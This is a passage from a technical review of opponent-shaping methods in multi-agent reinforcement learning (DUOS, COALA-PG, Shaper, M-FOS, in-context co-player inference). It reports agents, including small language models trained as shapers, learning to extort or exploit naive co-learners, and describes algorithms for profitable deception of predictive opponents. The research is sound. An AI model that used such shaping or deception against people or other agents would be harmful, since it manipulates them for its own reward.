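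Punishment helped less in CleanUp-Lite, a grid game in which apples grow only if someone does the unrewarded work of cleaning a river. Two PPO learners earned a combined reward of 14, compared with 18 for a PPO learner paired with a purely cooperative agent and 16 for one paired with a switching agent. The switching agent made the PPO learner clean somewhat more, but it also tried to zap its partner about twice as often as the cooperative agent did. These differences are only suggestive, because there were just five runs and the results varied widely between them. They fit the idea that retaliation works best against exploitation, since the main problem in this game was dividing up the work.

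### Searching for an update rule

Lee and colleagues searched by computer for an update rule instead of deriving one. Their method, DUOS, uses one network for the agent's policy, which starts at random in every new series of games, and another for the rule, which changes the policy after each match of 20 rounds. The rule sorts the rounds into five groups, one for each possible joint action in the previous round and one for the opening round. For each group, it receives the share of rounds in that group, how often the co-player cooperated in those rounds, the agent's probability of cooperating and the agent's average reward. It also receives the agent's payoff table, and then changes the agent's probability of cooperating in each group. It does not receive the co-player's policy or rewards.

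The researchers trained the rule to maximise the agent's average return over 100 matches, so that changes that help only after the co-player has adapted still count. The co-player was a copy of the agent in 40% of the training and a naive learner in another 40%. In the remaining 20%, it nearly always cooperated or nearly always defected. The researchers then trained agents to exploit the rule and added them as co-players.

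In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two copies of the finished rule cooperated in 93.4% of rounds over 50 matches, and in 99.8% by the end. Against a naive learner, however, the rule learned to exploit its opponent, which ended up cooperating in 92.9% of rounds while the DUOS agent cooperated in only 16.4%. When the researchers froze the agent's policy after the first match and replayed the series, the naive learner cooperated in just 14.1% of rounds. This suggests that the naive learner had kept cooperating because the agent's policy changed from match to match.

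In a tournament over five games, DUOS had the highest average score, 0.82 on a scale where 1 is the best result in each game and 0 the worst. Two earlier shaping methods scored 0.71 and 0.61, and naive learners scored 0.39. DUOS came first in the prisoner's dilemma even though it earned less than its co-player in six of its eight pairings, because the tournament counted total reward. The rule trained on the prisoner's dilemma also worked in two games it was not trained on, placing third of seven in Chicken and fifth of seven in the stag hunt.

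The Coin Game has too many situations for the rule to adjust each one separately, so there it could only weight the agent's updates. It sorted situations into nine groups by whose coin each player had last taken, and multiplied the updates in each group by a number between −1 and 1. After training, every multiplier was between 0.99 and 1.00, which made the rule an ordinary policy gradient, and it came third of five. The multipliers may have ended up near 1 only because they were capped there and larger steps would have been better. They also rescaled only the agent's own advantages, so they could not add information about how its actions affected the co-player, as Advantage Alignment does.

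## Grouping episodes to show how a co-player learns

An agent can learn from its own records how its actions change a co-player, if those records cover several of the co-player's updates. Some methods therefore join successive episodes with the same co-player into one long history and train the agent on all of it. This groups records by co-player and time, not by joint action, and doesn't change the rewards.

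Suppose a learner plays 20 episodes of ten rounds each, with the usual payoffs, against a co-player that updates its policy after every episode. The co-player starts out cooperating and continues if the learner reciprocates, but if the learner exploits it for an episode, it defects permanently. If the learner looks at each episode separately, defection always seems better. In the first episode it earns 50 instead of 30, and against a permanent defector it earns 10 instead of 0. But over the 20 joined episodes, defecting from the start earns 50 + 19 × 10 = 240, while reciprocating earns 600.

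To learn from this comparison, an agent must update more slowly than its co-player. The agent keeps its parameters fixed for the whole series of episodes, while the co-player, a naive learner, updates after each one. The agent also carries its memory from one episode to the next, so it can adjust its play as the co-player changes. Because the co-player's learning rule stays the same even as its policy changes, the agent faces a stationary environment and can use ordinary reinforcement learning.

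### Assigning credit across parallel games

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* derives the policy gradient for this situation, called COALA-PG. The difficulty is that a co-player usually plays a batch of B games in parallel and then updates on all of them together. A single action by the learner has roughly 1/B of the total influence on that update, but the update changes how the co-player behaves in all B games.

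The gradient is the expected value of

Σ ∇ log π(a | h) × (N + L) / B

where the sum runs over every action a in every game, and h is the history of that game, including earlier episodes. N is the reward still to come in the same game before the current episode ends. L is the reward from all later episodes, added up over all B games.

Suppose B is 16 and one defection immediately raises the learner's reward by 2. Through the co-player's next update, it also lowers the learner's reward by a total of 0.25 over the later episodes of each game, or by 4 across all 16 games. The defection therefore reduces the learner's total reward, but two other ways of assigning credit don't reflect this. Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), a method from 2022, averages later rewards over the batch but counts the current episode's rewards in full. A simpler rule treats each game as independent of the others.

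| Rule | Immediate gain | Later loss | Total credit for defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| COALA-PG | 2/16 = 0.125 | 4/16 = 0.25 | −0.125 |
| M-FOS | 2 | 4/16 = 0.25 | +1.75 |
| Each game separately | 2/16 = 0.125 | 0.25/16 = 0.016 | +0.109 |

Larger batches make the error worse, because the loss in each game shrinks while the immediate gain stays the same. The COALA-PG researchers reconstructed the M-FOS rule in the table from M-FOS's public code.

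Unlike LOLA, COALA-PG doesn't require second derivatives or the co-player's parameters and learning rule, but it does require knowing which games the co-player learns from together. If the co-player is another learning-aware agent, it doesn't update between episodes, so the parallel games are independent and it is correct to credit each one separately.

### Averaging memories instead of rewards

Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, deal with the batch differently. Their method, Shaper, uses one recurrent network, which updates an internal memory h at every step. The network keeps this memory across episodes and clears it only when the series ends. Before each step, Shaper mixes the memories from the B parallel games:

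h ← λ × (average h over all games) + (1 − λ) × h

Each copy of the agent therefore has some information about the other games that will influence the co-player's update, and setting λ below 1 preserves information about its own game. Shaper averages the agent's memory as it acts, unlike COALA-PG, which averages rewards to assign credit. Shaper does not need to assign credit to single actions because it trains with evolution strategies, which test random variations of the network's parameters and move toward those that receive the most reward over the whole series.

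Averaging the memories helped M-FOS learn faster in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but made no significant difference to Shaper in that game or to either method in matching pennies. Khan and colleagues suggest that M-FOS benefits because it remembers only one previous episode, while Shaper's longer memory already holds enough information.

Memory across episodes was more important. In one test the co-player stopped learning after two episodes, and the best response from then on was to stop influencing it and exploit it. Shaper averaged −0.8 a round, compared with −1.25 for a version that cleared its memory after every episode. In matching pennies with two-round episodes, Shaper won 0.5 a round and the version that cleared its memory won nothing. With 100-round episodes both won 0.5, because a single episode was then long enough to reveal how the co-player was playing.

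The researchers trained shaping agents against naive learners and then tested them against new ones. These are the average rewards, per round in the prisoner's dilemma and per episode in a grid version of it:

| Shaping agent | Prisoner's dilemma: agent, naive learner | Grid version: agent, naive learner |
|---|---|---|
| Shaper | −0.1, −2.8 | 22.4, 21.5 |
| M-FOS | −0.6, −2.3 | 15.5, 23.9 |
| Good Shepherd (no memory of its own) | −1.0, −1.3 | 16.2, 24.4 |
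| None (two naive learners) | −2.0, −2.0 | 5.6, 5.6 |

In the simple game, Shaper gained at the naive learner's expense, but in the grid version both did far better than two naive learners playing each other. Players in the grid version collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins, and the mix each player holds when they meet sets its probability of each action. By picking up most of the coins early in the series, especially the defect coins, Shaper's agent in effect reshaped its co-player's experience from inside the game. The naive learner was left holding mostly cooperate coins, received rewards while playing cooperatively, and learned to collect more cooperate coins.

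Khan and colleagues also found a problem with the Coin Game, which many earlier papers used. Good Shepherd scored 5.4 there and Shaper 4.6, even though Shaper's memory of what the co-player did should be an advantage. The positions of players and coins often show who has just defected, so an agent can retaliate without memory. A skilled agent can also take every coin before a beginner reaches it, which stops the beginner from learning.

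### COALA-PG in the prisoner's dilemma and a grid game

The COALA-PG experiments used payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for exploiting a cooperator and −1 for being exploited. Each series had 20 episodes of ten rounds each, and the naive learners updated on batches of 16 games. When COALA-PG agents trained only with naive learners, they first led the learners to cooperate and then exploited them toward the end of the series. Agents trained with M-FOS, or with separate credit for each game, defected from the beginning and earned less, which is consistent with the worked example.

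The researchers then trained four learning-aware agents together in a pool where 75% of their games were against naive learners. The agents were not told who they were facing. COALA-PG agents learned to cooperate with each other while exploiting the naive learners. Agents trained with either of the other two rules learned to defect against each other. COALA-PG agents also defected against each other when the researchers removed the naive learners from the pool.

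COALA-PG agents could also get M-FOS agents to cooperate. When the two kinds trained together, alongside naive learners, they averaged rewards of 0.850 and 0.853 per round, close to the 1 that full cooperation gives.

The harder test was CleanUp-lite, in which apples grow only if someone cleans the river. It is played on a five-by-four grid. The game starts with three patches of dirt, enough to stop all growth, and more keep appearing. A player can also zap the other, which freezes it for five steps.

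COALA-PG agents that trained only with naive learners got them to do more of the cleaning and less of the zapping. Both the agents and the naive learners had higher returns than with the other training rules. In a mixed pool, COALA-PG agents shared the cleaning more evenly, zapped less and again had higher returns than the baselines. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* plots these returns but doesn't list the values.

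Lee and colleagues rebuilt the method for their tournament of shaping algorithms because no code was available. Their version learned to exploit naive learners faster than the published one, but it didn't reproduce the cooperation in mixed pools, even after they matched the number of optimiser steps in the paper. The more important of the two prisoner's dilemma results therefore hasn't been independently reproduced, though other evidence suggests the same conclusion.

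### How two extortioners come to cooperate

To explain why agents that learn to exploit naive learners cooperate with each other, the COALA-PG researchers used a version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could calculate every gradient exactly. Against naive learners, their agents learned something close to extortion, a type of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extortioner makes cooperation worthwhile for the other player but keeps most of the benefit.

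For example, suppose an extortioner cooperates with probability 5/7 after its co-player cooperates and never after its co-player defects. With the payoffs above, a co-player that always cooperates earns 5/7 × 1 + 2/7 × (−1) = 0.43 a round, while the extortioner earns 5/7 × 1 + 2/7 × 2 = 1.29. A co-player that always defects soon earns 0 a round. A naive learner therefore moves toward cooperation, even though the extortioner earns three times as much.

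If two such players meet, each faces a co-player whose probability of cooperating is higher by 5/7 after cooperation than after defection, rather than a submissive partner it can exploit. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 but raises it by an average of 2 × 5/7 = 1.43 in the next round, so by Wolfe and Plotkin's condition each player gains by cooperating more. As each player does so, it also becomes more reciprocal, which strengthens the other's incentive, and both end up cooperating.

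This happens only if they keep learning from each other. Two extortioners with fixed policies soon end up in mutual defection, because one defection leads to another and neither agent resumes cooperating. Lee and colleagues' tournament fits this account. M-FOS and Shaper, which had trained only against naive learners, scored 1.42 and 1.35 a round against each other, when mutual cooperation would have given each 3 and mutual defection 1. But M-FOS agents that trained increasingly against each other instead of naive learners averaged 2.99.

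Learning-aware agents also need naive learners in the training pool. Without them, no agent updates during a series, so the histories contain no evidence that defection makes a co-player less cooperative later. In a mixed pool, learning-aware agents that began with a 1% chance of cooperating first learned to influence the naive learners and then to cooperate with each other.

Tit-for-tat isn't stable in a mixed pool either. Agents that started with it switched to strategies that influenced naive learners faster, but they still cooperated fully with each other. The same account explains why LOLA agents that anticipate only a few of the co-player's updates cooperate, while those that anticipate 20 try to extort each other and get little reward.

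### Learning within a single game

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) removes the artificial division between fast naive learners and slow learning-aware agents. Its agents have recurrent networks that process the whole record of the current game. The network's parameters stay fixed during a game, but its behaviour changes as the record grows, which researchers call in-context learning. A single game of 100 rounds can then replace the long series of games. If a defection makes the co-player less cooperative, the agent loses reward within the same game, so the ordinary return includes that loss.

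Each agent played half its training games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. The fixed strategy had five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating: one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible joint actions in the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of co-player it had. The learning agents learned to cooperate with each other under the same payoffs as in the COALA-PG experiments.

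Weis and colleagues obtained this result with two training methods. One was a standard policy-gradient method, A2C. The other, Predictive Policy Improvement, trains a model to predict actions, observations and rewards. The agent uses the model to simulate the next 15 rounds and estimate the value Q of each available action, and then chooses action a with probability proportional to

p(a | h) × e^(βQ)

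where p(a | h) is the model's prediction of what the agent would normally do. Every phase of training starts with a new network and uses all the games played so far, so old play remains in the data.

The researchers then changed the pool in two ways, and both changes led to mutual defection:

- They removed the fixed strategies, so agents met only other learning agents.
- They told each agent who it was facing, by giving it a fixed strategy's probabilities or a signal that the co-player was a learner.

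In either case, the agent no longer had to work out its co-player's type from the play. An agent that doesn't adapt during the game gives its co-player nothing to influence.

Weis and colleagues also produced each step toward cooperation separately. They first trained an agent only against fixed strategies, and it learned to find the best response to an unfamiliar strategy within a game. They then froze this agent and trained a second one against it. The second agent learned extortion, because the frozen agent reacted to pressure by cooperating more. Finally, they trained two extortioners against each other. Each drew more cooperation out of the other during a game, and parameter updates then made the change permanent.

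The A2C runs were less reliable at the last step. Pairs of extortioners at first moved toward cooperation, but with some random seeds they later fell back into defection. When extorting a victim, the A2C agent earned about 1.25 a round and the other method's agent earned about 0.9, slightly less than it would have earned from mutual cooperation.

A varied pool doesn't always have this effect. Piche and colleagues trained language models with earlier versions of themselves, and the models stayed greedy unless Advantage Alignment changed their updates. One possible reason is that some random strategies reciprocate strongly and others don't, so a learner can get more reward by telling them apart. The best response to a greedy model's earlier versions may be the same for all of them.

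### Language models that exploit naive learners

When only one player shapes the other, cooperation may never become mutual. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of small language models (gemma-2-2b-it) on repeated games. In each pair, a naive learner saw only the last joint action and updated after each 20-round episode, while a shaper updated after five episodes. The shaper's prompt also contained a running count of how often each joint action (CC, CD, DC and DD) had occurred in the series. The method uses these counts to inform the agent, not to weight its updates.

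In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gave each player a reward of 3, mutual defection gave 1, exploiting a cooperator gave 4 and being exploited gave 0. Two naive learners received 1.00 each. When a shaper played a naive learner, the shaper received 3.96 and the naive learner 0.10, which means that the shaper defected and the naive learner cooperated in almost every round. The result was much the same whether the naive learner initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time.

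This is worse than extortion, which leaves the victim better off cooperating than defecting. Here the naive learner could have earned at least 1 per round by always defecting. During training, the shaper cut its cooperation sharply, held it steady for a while, then slowly withdrew most of what was left. Because the naive learner nearly always cooperated, it may not have tried defecting often enough to discover in time that defection had become the better choice. The scores come from games played after training, so they don't show whether the learner would eventually have recovered.

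The shaper gained its advantage by training across the co-player's updates, not by having extra information. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners a count of the joint actions in the current episode, both still ended up with 1.00.

The same method helped both players when the shaper's own interests favoured cooperation:

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper, naive learner |
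|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88, 2.86 |

In the stag hunt, two players who hunted stag got 4 each, and two who hunted hare got 1 each. Nine out of ten pairs of naive learners settled on hare, while every pair with a shaper settled on stag. In the second game, the researchers raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, so it isn't a pure case of experience reshaping. But the naive learner's reward for each outcome stayed the same, so the rise in the reward it received, from 1.00 to 2.86, shows that a shaper can lead a selfish learner out of mutual defection.

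Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs didn't work, because the shaper then cooperated while the naive learner defected. A shaper can't teach its co-player anything if it cooperates unconditionally.

These were small models choosing between two single-word moves in simple games, so larger models that can talk to each other may behave differently. But other kinds of learner can be exploited in this way too. In *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026) analyse opponents that predict a player's next move from how often it has chosen each action. A player can profit by acting one way until the opponent expects it, then switching. Their "deception bonus" measures how much more this earns than the best fixed strategy, and they give algorithms for finding the best deception.

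### What the history must contain

A joined history shows the consequences of provoking a co-player only if the co-player adapts before the history ends. A co-player that needs thousands of games to change its behaviour would look like a fixed strategy in a series of 20 episodes, and the best response to many fixed strategies is to defect. In the COALA-PG prisoner's dilemma, the naive learners' learning rate was about 17 times that of the learning-aware agents. In CleanUp-lite, naive learners that started from scratch would have needed far too many episodes to become competent, so for the mixed pool the researchers started them as copies of the current learning-aware agents.

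The end of the history is also a problem, because rewards after it don't count. In the opening example, a learner that reciprocates for 19 episodes and defects throughout the last earns 620 instead of 600. COALA-PG agents did exploit naive learners late in the series. If the two players would keep meeting, the training data leave out what the learner would later lose by defecting.

The co-players a learner meets after training must also resemble those it trained with. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, M-FOS and Shaper each earned about 3.9 a round in Chicken against a naive learner, which swerved. Against each other, both kept driving straight and earned 0.06 and 0.26, although either could have earned at least 1 by always swerving.

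The rebuilt COALA-PG agent, which had trained only with naive learners, came last of nine in the tournament's prisoner's dilemma. It barely beat the naive learner, 2.02 to 1.93. One possible reason is that the tournament's naive learner followed exact gradients, while those in the original experiments learned from noisy samples.
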